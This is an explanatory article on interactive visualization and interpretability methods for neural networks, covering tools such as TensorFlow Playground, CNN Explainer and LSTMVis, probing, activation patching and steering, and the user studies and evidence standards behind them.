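# Interactive visualization as a tool for understanding neural networks

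## What is drawn inside a network, and how a drawing can be tested

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, its *weights*. A training procedure written by people adjusts the weights over many examples until the program does some task well, such as labelling photographs or predicting the next word of a text. Nobody sets the weights by hand, and a large language model has billions of them, so a person reading them would learn almost nothing about why the model answers as it does.

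To look for structure inside a neural network, researchers draw its weights, or the intermediate numbers it computes on its way to an answer, as heatmaps, scatter plots, diagrams or synthesised images. Many of these drawings run in a web browser, where the viewer can type in a new input or click on a part and watch the picture change. Visualization is one approach within interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do.

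People find patterns easily, and some of the patterns they find in a network have nothing to do with how it computes. Going from a picture to a claim about the network requires knowing what the picture leaves out and running a test that the claim could fail.

### A network small enough to work by hand

Take a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each either 0 or 1. Its task is to output 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Between the inputs and the output sit two *units*. Each unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative:

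$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2) \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1) \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

All the weights into the units equal 1 here, and the weights from the units to the output are 1 and −2.

| Inputs | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A unit's *activation* is the number it outputs for a given input. Units that work side by side form a *layer*, and their activations together form a vector. For the inputs 1, 1, the layer's vector is (2, 1). Weights stay fixed once training ends, so a drawing of them describes the network in general. Activations change with every input, so a drawing of activations describes what the network did with the particular inputs chosen. The output formula also gives a first example of a *direction*. Up to a constant scale, $h_1 - 2h_2$ measures how far the vector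 extends along (1, −2), which is the network's answer.

Image networks apply one small set of weights at every position of the picture, producing a grid of activations called a *channel*. Researchers usually treat a channel as one unit. A language network must first turn words into numbers, so it keeps a table with one vector, called an *embedding*, for each word. Training adjusts this table along with the other weights. Networks also produce embeddings of images and whole sentences.

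### The running vector of a transformer

Most current language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which may be words or fragments of words. For example, the open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). A transformer converts each token to its embedding and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. *Attention* moves information between positions in the text (in models that write text, only from earlier positions to later ones). A *multilayer perceptron*, or MLP, is a larger version of the small network above and works on each position separately.

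Neither part replaces the vector at a position. Each adds to it:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the vector after attention has added to it. This running vector is called the *residual stream*. Barez and colleagues unroll the formula to show that the vector at any layer equals the original embedding plus everything the components have added so far. Researchers can therefore ask what a single component contributed, although the formula omits a rescaling step and the separation between components is only approximate. After the last layer, an *unembedding* step turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

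### Flattening hundreds of dimensions

A vector of two numbers is a point on a sheet of paper. The vectors inside a transformer hold hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a sheet has two axes, so every flat drawing of them throws something away. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) throws away the directions along which the data vary least. Given $n$ vectors $x_i$ with average $\bar{x}$, it computes the covariance matrix $C$ and looks for directions $v$ that satisfy

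$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})(x_i-\bar{x})^\top, \qquad Cv = \lambda v$$

Each $\lambda$ is the variance of the data along its direction $v$. A scatter plot uses the two directions with the largest $\lambda$ as axes, and the coordinate of each vector $x_i$ along an axis $v$ is $v \cdot (x_i-\bar{x})$.

The little network's four activation vectors, (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1), show what can go wrong with PCA. Their average is (1, 0.25), and the direction of greatest variance, about (0.87, 0.48), accounts for 93% of the variance. Along this direction the four inputs land at −1.00, −0.12, −0.12 and 1.24, ordered by how many 1s they contain, but no single cut separates the inputs that give 1 from those that give 0. The discarded direction, with 7% of the variance, does separate them. It puts the two inputs that give 1 at −0.22 and the other two at 0.27 and 0.17. PCA keeps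 what varies most, which may not be what the network relies on. t-SNE and UMAP try instead to keep neighbours together, and have distortions of their own.

### What interaction adds, and for whom

The maker of a static figure chooses the inputs, the layer and the angle of view. An interactive figure leaves some of those choices to the viewer, who can change the input, zoom in on a dense group of points, filter out most of them, or select an item in one view and see it highlighted in another. GAN Lab, by Kahng, Thorat and colleagues (2018), is a browser tool for experimenting with networks that generate data. Several linked views update together while a network trains, and the viewer can advance the training one step at a time.

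PatchLens, a browser tool built by Lincroft and colleagues, lets people without a technical background drag a piece of a language model's internal state from one sentence into another. This freedom changed what people did in a study of 61 such participants, where 21 of the 32 PatchLens users wrote their own prompts, compared with 1 of the 29 users of an established teaching tool. The comparison of what the two groups knew afterwards was inconclusive.

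*Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) surveys the purposes for which people use such tools. Teaching, debugging and discovery call for different standards. A teacher draws something already understood, and the drawing succeeds if the learner understands it too. An engineer who is debugging looks for a fault, and if repairing it makes the network work, the matter is mostly settled. In discovery, nobody knows the answer beforehand, so only a further test can confirm what the picture seems to show.

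The same visualization can help researchers debug code and form hypotheses. In *Neural Network Visualization* (1989), Wejchert and Tesauro at IBM animated the weights of very small networks during training. Watching the animation, they found errors in their code and noticed that failed runs usually went wrong early, when the weights into one unit had taken the wrong signs. They suggested starting the weights off in better directions, a hypothesis that still needed its own experiment.

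Statisticians call these stages *exploratory* and *confirmatory* analysis. Exploratory analysis searches data for patterns and questions that nobody had specified. Confirmatory analysis tests a hypothesis fixed in advance, often on new data, as *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) sets out. John Tukey, who championed exploratory analysis, argued in *We Need Both Exploratory and Confirmatory* (1980) that science needs both, and called the eye examining a picture "the best finder we have of the wholly unanticipated". Gelman (2025), in *"Exploratory data analysis" and "confirmatory data analysis" are the same thing*, objects to the division because graphs and significance tests are both ways of checking a model. This objection is fair when the model implies what the graph should look like, but it helps much less when someone has tried forty prompts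 in a browser and kept the most striking one. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, worry about this "seductive allure" of visualization. They accept using a picture to form an intuition, provided that the intuition becomes a hypothesis which another method could refute.

### From looking to intervening

Suppose a scatter plot of sentence vectors shows past-tense sentences on the left and present-tense sentences on the right. To test this pattern, a researcher can measure the separation on sentences that weren't used to find it and compare the result with what chance would give. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a demanding comparison with the scores that the same method produces on copies of the network with random weights. If $k$ out of $B$ random copies score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is $(k+1)/(B+1)$.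 If none of 99 random copies scores as well, the p-value is 0.01.

The next step is to train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the labels of examples from a trained network's activations alone (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). High accuracy means that the information is present in the activations, unless the probe has memorised its examples. To check for memorisation, Hewitt and Liang trained the same probe on randomised labels and subtracted its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real ones. The difference tended to be large for simple linear probes and small for more flexible ones.

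Even a perfectly accurate probe can recover a property that the network never uses. In the small network above, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the same activations, so no probe could distinguish them. If we add a third unit, $h_3 = x_1$, with a weight of zero to the output, a probe can predict the first input perfectly by reading $h_3$. But deleting $h_3$ would not change the network's output.

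Trained networks behave in much the same way. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Yet a probe recovered tense from one of these networks with 83% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, and did no better on a network trained on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses. Much of the information about tense came from word embeddings already trained on other text. When the embeddings started out random, accuracy fell to about 63%, still above chance.

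They then tried an artificial task in which the network had to judge whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. They inserted a c at random into half the strings. The c was irrelevant to the task, but a probe still detected it well above chance.

To find out whether a network uses something, researchers have to intervene by changing the inside of the network and watching its output. *Ablation* removes a component. Setting $h_2$ to zero in the little network changes the output for 1, 1 from 0 to 2 and leaves the other three correct. But the replacement value matters a good deal, because setting $h_2$ to its average, 0.25, makes all four outputs wrong. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation, but they generally recommend a more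 targeted technique than either.

In *activation patching*, a researcher runs a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and stores the activations. The same model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher then runs the Colosseum sentence again, but replaces the vector at one layer and position with the stored one. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that vector was enough to carry the difference between the two landmarks. Repeating this across layers and positions produces a map of where the difference matters.

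The map covers only what differs between the two sentences. Both are in English and both need a place as the answer, so the experiment cannot identify the parts that handle English or questions about places. Copying a good activation into a corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient for the behaviour, while copying a corrupted activation into a good run tests whether the original is necessary. The two tests can disagree when either of two components can do the job alone, because breaking one may then change little. Language models contain such backups, and in one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, they compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

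In *steering*, researchers add a multiple of a fixed vector to the activations, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, and check whether the model's behaviour changes with $\alpha$. For example, a suitable $v$ can make a model refuse requests.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort this evidence by Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, which rises from association through intervention to counterfactuals (what would have happened in this particular case). Looking, measuring and probing provide evidence only of association. Ablation, patching and steering are interventions, so they support claims about effects on the tested prompts. They do not establish that a component is *the* mechanism, since another route through the network might produce the same effect, and a steering vector may mix several concepts. In a pilot study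 of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half used wording that could suggest more than the evidence supported. The exact share deserves little weight because it depends heavily on how one reads verbs like "encodes".

### From Hinton diagrams to *Distill*

Researchers were drawing networks long before they had these tests. In the 1980s they used *Hinton diagrams*, named after Geoffrey Hinton, which lay out weights as a grid of squares. Each square's area shows the size of a weight and its colour shows the sign (*Hinton graph of weight matrix and bias vector*, Neural Network Toolbox manual page, 2005). Wejchert and Tesauro found the grid too unlike the network's layout and poor at showing change, so they drew the weights as triangles along the connections.

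In a 2014 paper, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus projected the activations of an image network back into pixels. Early layers responded to edges, and deeper ones to more complex patterns. Hohman and colleagues note that this paper often gets the credit for making visualization popular in machine learning, and that the technique also helped with debugging. In 2015, Andrej Karpathy and colleagues examined the units of text-reading networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line.

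Karpathy also put small image networks into the browser, where visitors could run them and watch the activations. Chris Olah wrote illustrated web essays on the mathematics of deep learning. Kahng and colleagues name both as inspirations for the interactive tools that followed.

Olah then co-edited *Distill*, an online journal for machine learning research that operated from 2016 to 2021. It launched publicly in March 2017, when Nielsen (2017) wrote in the journal that the word "readers" was no longer enough for people who could work directly with the models in an article. The journal's home page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, listed its aims: diagrams that react to the reader, new notations and images that might lead to discoveries, more transparency about machine learning, and academic credit for work that does not fit in a PDF. Reviewers judged articles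 on their contribution to the research community's dialogue, their communication and their scientific integrity. They assessed integrity partly by checking that the high-level description of a result matched the result itself, which is close to what Joshi and colleagues ask for.

Writing a Distill article often took more than 100 hours, and editors sometimes spent another 50 on it. In July 2021 the volunteer editors, several of them burnt out, announced a hiatus that became indefinite. Distill (2021) explained that they no longer believed a journal's name made institutions take interactive work more seriously. They thought the bottleneck was the effort such articles demand and the rare combination of scientific and design skill they require. They left the template open to anyone and recommended that authors publish on their own websites.

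## TensorFlow Playground and other tools for learners

TensorFlow Playground is a web page where visitors can build a small neural network and watch it train. A team at Google released it in 2016 for people who wanted a feel for neural networks without writing code. Smilkov, Carter and colleagues (2017) point out in *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks* that experts rely on experience as much as theory to choose the number of units, the training speed and other settings. Getting that experience normally requires coding and training many networks.

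Every data point in the Playground has two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$. In the usual task, each point belongs to one of two classes, and the network predicts the class from the coordinates. The page shows the network from left to right, with the inputs first, then one or more layers of *hidden units*, then the output. Curves join the units, with thickness showing the size of each weight and colour showing its sign.

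Each unit's box contains a small heatmap, where the colour at each position shows the unit's activation for one pair of input values. A larger heatmap on the right shows the network's output in the same way, with the data points drawn on top. The heatmaps update as the network trains, next to a graph of the *loss*, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce.

TensorFlow Playground's design follows the principle of *direct manipulation*, in which users act directly on what is displayed and changes are "rapid, incremental and reversible". Users can add a layer, change the data or adjust the training speed and see the effect at once. The page's web address records the current settings, so users can share an experiment by copying the link. Smilkov and colleagues used such links to build step-by-step lessons.

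### A session with the Playground

The circle data set has one class in a disc at the centre and the other in a ring around it. Suppose the visitor chooses one hidden layer of units like those in the small network of the previous section. Each unit's heatmap is then flat on one side of a straight line, where the unit outputs zero, and rises steadily on the other. One such unit cannot fence in a disc. With two, there is always some direction in which neither unit's output grows, so the region stays open on that side. Three are enough if they point 120 degrees apart:

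$$h_k = \max(0,\; x_1\cos\theta_k + x_2\sin\theta_k), \quad \theta_k = 0^\circ, 120^\circ, 240^\circ \qquad y = b - (h_1 + h_2 + h_3)$$

A positive $y$ means the inner class. At distance $r$ from the centre, the three activations add up to between $0.87r$ and $r$. The output therefore changes sign along a regular hexagon whose edge lies between $b$ and $1.15b$ from the centre. If the hexagon fits into the gap between the disc and the ring, the network classifies every point correctly. Training may find a different solution, but the visitor can follow it in the same way, from half-shaded squares in the hidden layer to a closed shape at the output.

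The Playground also offers $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ as inputs. With them, the network needs no hidden units to produce a circular boundary, because $y = b^2 - x_1^2 - x_2^2$ is zero on a circle.

The spiral is much harder. Its two classes wind around each other, so a straight line out from the centre passes from one to the other several times, and the network's output has to change sign each time. Visitors add layers, units and extra inputs until the network works. People on Reddit competed to solve it and posted screenshots of their successful networks. Smilkov and colleagues saw onlookers laugh and gasp as a network failed to separate the classes.

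A visitor can also ruin a perfectly good network by raising the *learning rate*, $\eta$, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. A step changes a weight $w$ against the slope of the loss $L$:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{dL}{dw}$$

For a single weight with the loss $L = w^2/2$, which is lowest at $w = 0$, the slope is $w$, so each step at learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the weight by $1-\eta$. At $\eta = 0.1$, a weight that starts at 1 goes to 0.9, then 0.81, and on towards zero. At $\eta = 3$, each step multiplies it by −2, so it goes to −2, then 4, then −8. A real network has a more complicated loss, but it can overshoot in the same way. Smilkov and colleagues show a network trained at the Playground's maximum learning rate, with thick curves, glaring heatmaps and the data still misclassified after many passes. In other failed runs, the weights instead shrink to zero.

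### Why the picture is complete, and only for two inputs

A Playground heatmap shows a unit's output for every input in the square, down to the resolution of the screen. Very few pictures of neural networks are this complete. Nobody had to choose which inputs to display, so a pattern in the heatmap can't be an accident of the chosen examples.

TensorFlow Playground can draw a unit's response across the whole input range because there are only two inputs. Trying 100 values of each input takes 10,000 evaluations for two inputs, a million for three and $10^{20}$ for ten. Even with unlimited computation, the screen would have only two axes. Someone drawing a unit with ten inputs could show only some of its responses, either by holding eight inputs fixed or by using a sample of examples.

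A complete picture of a unit doesn't show whether the network relies on it, as with the unused third unit in the previous section. Smilkov and colleagues describe an oversized network in which several units in the first hidden layer had essentially learned to separate the classes by themselves. In networks with such redundancy, many other units have little effect on the result. A viewer can often spot these units in a network this small by following the weights that lead out of each one, but finding them in a large network requires ablation.

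Smilkov and colleagues ended with the open question of whether direct manipulation could help researchers as well as students. New results often need more data and computing power than a browser offers, but the group thought that minimal "research playgrounds" might still produce insights. The answer depends largely on whether behaviour seen in two dimensions also occurs in thousands.

Kahng and colleagues, who included two of the Playground's authors, faced this problem directly in GAN Lab. A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into fake data, and a discriminator, which learns to tell the fakes from real examples. GANs typically produce images, but those in GAN Lab produce points on a plane. This lets the tool show the discriminator as a heatmap like the Playground's, and the generator as a square grid that folds and stretches into the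 shape of the data. Users can watch *mode collapse*, a common fault in which the fakes bunch up in one place. Kahng and colleagues think the general workings of training carry over to larger GANs, but they call it an open research problem whether particular behaviours such as mode collapse would readily reappear in them.

### From points to photographs and text

Wang, Turko and colleagues (2020) decided against using two-dimensional data in *CNN Explainer* because learners can find it hard to apply what they learn from it to realistic networks. Their tool runs a small image classifier already trained on ten everyday categories, such as pizza and school buses. Each image is 64 pixels square with three colour values per pixel, which makes 12,288 inputs.

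Like the Playground, CNN Explainer draws a heatmap for each unit, but its heatmap shows one channel's activations across the positions of a single photograph, so it changes when the visitor uploads another. A learner used to the Playground could easily think it shows how the unit responds to every input. CNN Explainer shows more of the arithmetic than the Playground does. Clicking on a heatmap starts an animation of a small grid of weights sliding over the image, and another click shows the multiplication with the actual numbers.

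Cho, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Explainer*, do much the same for text. Their page runs GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, inside the visitor's browser. The visitor types a sentence, follows its tokens through the layers and sees the probabilities of the next token. A slider controls the *temperature* $T$, which people often describe as a creativity setting. It enters the calculation when the model turns the score $z_i$ of each token into a probability:

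$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 88% at a temperature of $T = 1$, 98% at $T = 0.5$ and 73% at $T = 2$. Raising the temperature makes the choice more random but doesn't change the tokens' ranking.

Browsers struggle to run large models, so *AnimatedLLM* (Kasner and Dušek, 2026) uses recorded outputs of several open models, including Olmo 3 and Qwen 3, on preselected prompts. The page animates these recordings in five languages. Learners can pause and step through the process, but they cannot enter their own sentences, which removes most of the direct manipulation. Kasner and Dušek report generally positive feedback from high-school students on early versions, but they did not run a formal study.

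### What the user studies measured

*NeuroViz* (Sharma and Rawassizadeh, 2026) returns to small networks and the training process. It was designed to show the order of events within a training step, which the Playground hides. Green pulses travel forwards through the network as it computes an answer. Red pulses then carry the error backwards, and each weight changes only when the error reaches its unit. Equations beside the network update with the current numbers.

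They compared NeuroViz with six other tools in a study of 31 graduate students, all of whom had already studied neural networks. The other tools included Netron, which displays the structure of a saved network, and LLM Visualization, a three-dimensional tour of a small language model. Participants explored each tool for five to seven minutes, in random order, and then filled in questionnaires. The averages were:

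| Tool | Usability (0–100) | Workload (1–5, lower is better) | Trust (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroViz | 81.0 | 1.68 | 4.20 |
| TensorFlow Playground | 77.8 | 1.75 | 3.93 |
| LLM Visualization | 67.2 | 2.11 | 3.85 |
| Transformer Explainer | 66.9 | 2.15 | 3.89 |
| CNN Explainer | 65.5 | 2.27 | 3.94 |
| GAN Lab | 64.9 | 2.19 | 3.82 |
| Netron | 59.8 | 2.38 | 3.63 |

NeuroViz ranked first in every column, but its lead over the ten-year-old Playground could easily be due to chance (p = 0.455 for usability, before any correction). Twelve participants named the Playground as the most effective tool, and 10 named NeuroViz.

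Testing six pairs of tools calls for a correction, but Sharma and Rawassizadeh applied it twice, multiplying each p-value by six and also dividing the significance threshold by six. They report four significant differences in usability and none in workload. With a single correction, NeuroViz does significantly better than every tool except the Playground on both measures, so the published results understate its advantage over those tools.

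A bigger problem is that nobody tested what the students had learned. They rated how easy the tool was to use and whether they felt they could rely on it, but a student could give top marks on both and still be unable to explain why a particular weight went up. These students also knew the material beforehand, so their ratings may reflect how well a drawing matched what they already understood. The evaluation of CNN Explainer is similarly limited. Wang and colleagues observed 16 students and collected favourable ratings, but had no comparison group.

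Cho and colleagues included a quiz in the 2026 version of their paper. They gave 90 people who knew little about generative AI either Transformer Explainer, an illustrated blog post or a series of videos. After up to 45 minutes of study, everyone answered seven multiple-choice questions from memory. Transformer Explainer users got 73.3% right, significantly more than either other group (p = 0.021 for both). Video watchers rated their own understanding about as highly as the tool's users did, but scored no better than the blog's readers. Self-ratings alone would not have shown the difference between the tool and the videos.

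People took the quiz right after the session, so it doesn't show how much they retained. The tool's users did comparatively badly on the MLP, the one topic without its own interactive elements, which suggests interaction may have helped, but this is based on a single question. Less encouragingly, Lincroft and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which interactive articles improved understanding of three topics, including fairness, but scores on language models fell in every group.

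### Showing users the inside of a chatbot

A few prototypes give ordinary users a view into the chatbot they are talking to. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues at Harvard, 2024) presents a panel that displays the user's apparent age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, as read from the activations of the open model LLaMa2Chat-13B. The team generated 13,900 conversations in which language models played users of a known type. They added an unfinished sentence about the attribute being probed, such as the user's age, to each conversation and trained linear probes on the activations at the sentence's last token. The best probes were 94% to 98% accurate on conversations held back from training.

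Users can also pin an attribute to a chosen value, which steers the model in ten of its layers. Chen and colleagues trained a second set of probes at the end of the user's own message. These read the attributes slightly less accurately than the first set but were better for steering, changing the answers as intended on 93% to 100% of the test questions, compared with 80% to 93% for the first set. Steering also had some unwelcome effects. The model had suggested direct flights to Hawaii, but after the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were none.

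Nineteen people, mostly students and researchers, then asked the chatbot for advice on clothes, travel and exercise. After six turns, the panel matched their own descriptions 78% of the time. It was less accurate for women (58.6% over all turns) than for men (70.4%). Nearly half the participants found biased answers by using the controls. One asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, lowered his socioeconomic status on the panel and got an eight-day itinerary. The same man received suggestions for dresses while the panel showed him as female, so the panel correctly displayed the model's mistaken assumption about him. Most participants wanted to see such a display, although five described the experience as uncomfortable.

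Displays like this can also raise trust without bringing other benefits. At MIT, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, asked 80 people to write instructions for an emotional-support chatbot. About half of them saw a chart of predicted traits, such as empathy and sycophancy, computed from the model's activations. They trusted the chatbot somewhat more than the others did (5.60 against 5.13 out of 7), but they revised their instructions no more often and felt no better able to predict its behaviour. The chart also measured some traits better than others. In a test using prompts written to express each trait to a set degree, that degree accounted for 73% to 90% of the variation in the scores for five traits, but only 34% for hallucination.

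PatchLens goes further than either by letting users test whether a piece of the model's internal state affects the answer. In the comparison with Transformer Explainer, PatchLens users answered 7.4 of 13 questions correctly on average, against 8.7 for the other group. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 2.8 fewer correct answers to 0.3 more, so a real disadvantage is possible. The two groups rated their own understanding almost equally. PatchLens users wrote far more prompts, but the tool shows nothing until they enter one, whereas Transformer Explainer opens with an example already running. PatchLens users complained mostly about operating the interface, while the other group struggled more with jargon. Lincroft and colleagues also warn that a successful drag tests only one layer and one position for one pair of sentences, and that a beginner cannot see from the resulting picture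 how narrow the test was.

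## Visual analytics systems for people who build networks

Engineers who build neural networks want to know why a network fails and what to change. The field of *visual analytics* develops interactive tools for this kind of work, in machine learning and many other areas. *State of the Art of Visual Analytics for eXplainable Deep Learning* (La Rosa, Blasilli et al., 2023) cites a common definition of the field as "the science of analytical reasoning supported by interactive visual interfaces". Its main conference is IEEE VIS, and its main journal is *IEEE Transactions on Visualization and Computer Graphics*.

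Visual analytics researchers call their tools *systems*. A system combines automated analysis with several linked views of the same data. In a paper about a system, the researchers typically interview the people they hope will use it, turn the answers into design goals, build views to meet those goals, and report case studies in which experts try the system. *In Defence of Visual Analytics Systems* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counts 30 such papers among the 111 full papers at the 2021 conference.

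### LSTMVis and the search for matching phrases

Before transformers took over, many language networks were *recurrent*. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and updates a vector at each word:

$$h_t = \mathrm{RNN}(x_t,\; h_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the embedding of word $t$, and $h_t$ holds the layer's activations after the network has processed that word. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a recurrent network whose update rule helps it keep information for longer.

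Karpathy and colleagues examined the units of LSTM networks by hand. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) built *LSTMVis*, a browser tool that searches for patterns across many units at once. They first met with a language processing group and a computational biology group, and decided to serve two kinds of user: architects, who design new networks, and trainers, who apply known designs to their own data. Both kinds of user needed to form a hypothesis about what the units capture, refine or reject it, and compare models.

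LSTMVis draws each unit as a line that rises and falls along the text. The user drags the mouse over a phrase and sets a threshold $\tau$. The tool then selects the units that stay at or above the threshold for the whole phrase:

$$S = \{\,c : h_{t,c} \ge \tau \ \text{ for every word } t \text{ in the phrase}\,\}$$

The user can also require these units to be below the threshold at the word before or after, which removes units that are active nearly everywhere. The tool then searches the corpus for other passages that activate the same units and ranks them by how many of the selected units are active throughout. It breaks ties in favour of passages with fewer other active units. If the selection contains units 12, 40 and 77, a passage that activates those three and unit 90 ranks above one that activates the three and five others. Both rank above a passage that activates only 12 and 40. The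 user sees the top 50 matches, one per row, and can colour the words by part of speech or any other label.

Strobelt and colleagues first tried this on an artificial language of brackets nested up to four deep. When they selected a stretch at the fourth level, the matches were other stretches at that level. Because they knew the language's rules, this was a fair test of whether the tool could find a real pattern.

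They then examined an LSTM that had learned to predict the next word in *Wall Street Journal* articles. They selected "a very marked improvement", with the units switching off at the last word. The matches were all noun phrases that began with different words. Selecting "has invited" produced mostly verb phrases. The network had received no grammatical labels, so the matches suggested that it had learned to tell the two kinds of phrase apart.

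Fifty matches for a phrase the researchers picked are weak evidence, and Strobelt and colleagues wrote that the tool "cannot confirm or deny" such a hypothesis. They tested the hypothesis outside the tool by computing the set of active units for every noun and verb phrase of more than one word in a labelled part of the corpus. When they applied PCA to these sets, the noun phrases and verb phrases fell into largely separate regions. This is much better evidence, because it covers all the phrases and PCA does not use the labels. It is still only an association, though. Noun phrases and verb phrases contain different words, so some of the separation could come directly from the word embeddings, as some of the information about tense did in the experiments by Ravichander and colleagues. A comparison with an untrained network would help to settle this, and ablating the units would show whether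 the network's next-word predictions depend on them.

LSTMVis also showed that single units rarely had a clear meaning in networks trained on text or DNA, apart from units for quotes, brackets and commas. Single units did have clear meanings in a network trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs, where one unit switched on at the start of a familiar chord progression and off when the progression resolved.

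A genomics researcher debugging his network with the tool noticed that one layer was using very few of its units. Casual visitors did less with it. Only about 10% of users tried the online demo, and most of them kept to the data sets shown in the introductory video.

### Following groups of examples, or a whole data set

Kahng, Andrews and colleagues (2017) designed ActiVis with more than 15 engineers, researchers and data scientists at Facebook, and the company installed it on its machine learning platform. These users sometimes followed a single familiar example through a network and sometimes compared whole groups, so ActiVis puts both in one table. Each row is an example or a group, each column is a unit, and darker cells mean stronger activations. A scatter plot shows the examples in two dimensions, much as Google's Embedding Projector does for embeddings. The paper illustrates the system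 with an imaginary engineer, Susan, who trains a network to sort questions into six types. The rows for the six types look quite different, but their points overlap in the scatter plot. She finds that the network often mistakes questions about numbers, such as "What is the diameter of a golf ball?", for requests for a description, and suspects the opening words are the cause. The row for all questions starting with "What is" shows no clear pattern, so she trains new networks that consider longer runs of words. The example ends without giving the results of this retraining, which would have tested her guess.

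Summit, by Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019), summarises a whole data set so that the user doesn't have to choose examples. It covers InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and the 1.2 million images in ImageNet. For every image, Summit records which channels respond most strongly in each layer, then counts how often each channel is among them for each class. It also records which channels in the previous layer contributed most to them. Summit combines these counts into a graph for each class, which an algorithm trims to the most important channels and connections. The graph for tench, a freshwater fish, includes a channel that seems to respond to hands holding a fish, and this channel receives input from others for scales, people and fish. Presumably many of the photographs show anglers with their catch. Hohman, Park and colleagues describe the network's answer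 as dependent on the channel. The counts show that the channel is often active and receives these signals, but only an ablation would show how many tench the network would miss without it.

Other tools concentrate on a model's behaviour. With Google's What-If Tool, a user can, for example, raise an applicant's income in a loan data set and see whether the model's decision changes. Google's Language Interpretability Tool does the same kind of work for text. *The Role of Interactive Visualization in Explaining (Large) NLP Models* (Brath, Keim and colleagues, 2023) describes how this second tool links a map of embeddings, a bar chart of the model's predictions, a heatmap of influential words and an attention diagram. The paper also compares a language model's top suggestions for two inputs. For "Jane worked as a", they were waitress, teacher and nurse, while for "Jim" they were mechanic, carpenter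 and salesman. This experiment changes only the name, so it shows that the name affects the answer, but it can't show which units are responsible.

### How the field sorts its tools

The 2018 survey by Hohman and colleagues sorts this work by six questions: why, who, what, how, when and where. "Who" separates people who develop models from people who use them and from non-experts. "Why" covers the purposes described earlier, as well as choosing between models. "When" separates visualization during training from visualization afterwards. By this scheme, LSTMVis helps developers understand a network after it has been trained, while TensorFlow Playground teaches non-experts by showing them a network as it trains.

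Five years later, La Rosa and colleagues analysed more than 60 papers on deep learning. They call the advantages of the systems "undeniable", but most of the systems helped people explore models without helping them test their ideas. La Rosa and colleagues want more tools for end users and more support for confirmatory and what-if analysis, including changes to a model's internals.

### Expert opinion and checked findings

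*Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (Subramonyam and Hullman, 2023) examines how such papers support their claims, based on a close reading of 52 papers, including those on LSTMVis, ActiVis, Summit and the What-If Tool. The sample included only papers that explained how their tool could lead to changes in a model or its data, so evidence of such changes should have been easier to find there than in the field at large.

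| Evidence in the paper | Papers (of 52) |
|---|---|
| Case study or worked scenario | 52 |
| Users' opinions of the tool | 34 |
| A change that someone actually made after using the tool | 27 |
| The effect of such a change | 19 |
| Measured performance of users | 8 |

Most of the 19 papers that described an effect reported a change in accuracy or error, but even a clear improvement doesn't prove that the user's insight was correct. In one case study, an expert examined an image network, added batch normalization (a step that rescales activations during training) and retrained it, which lowered the error by 9%. Batch normalization helps many image networks, so the improvement is weak evidence that the expert had found the real fault. Only a couple of the 52 papers tested the insights themselves, for example by checking whether they held for other data or another network. More often, the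 researchers accepted an expert's judgment. In three papers, the experts consulted about the design were the researchers themselves.

Subramonyam and Hullman also object that a few successful examples show only that a tool can help, while the usual claim is that it does. Researchers rarely report how many scenarios they tried before choosing the ones they present, though Strobelt and colleagues disclosed that they had explored many models and data sets for LSTMVis. Leaving out this information matters because experiments discussed in a later section have found that many of the insights people draw from ordinary charts are false.

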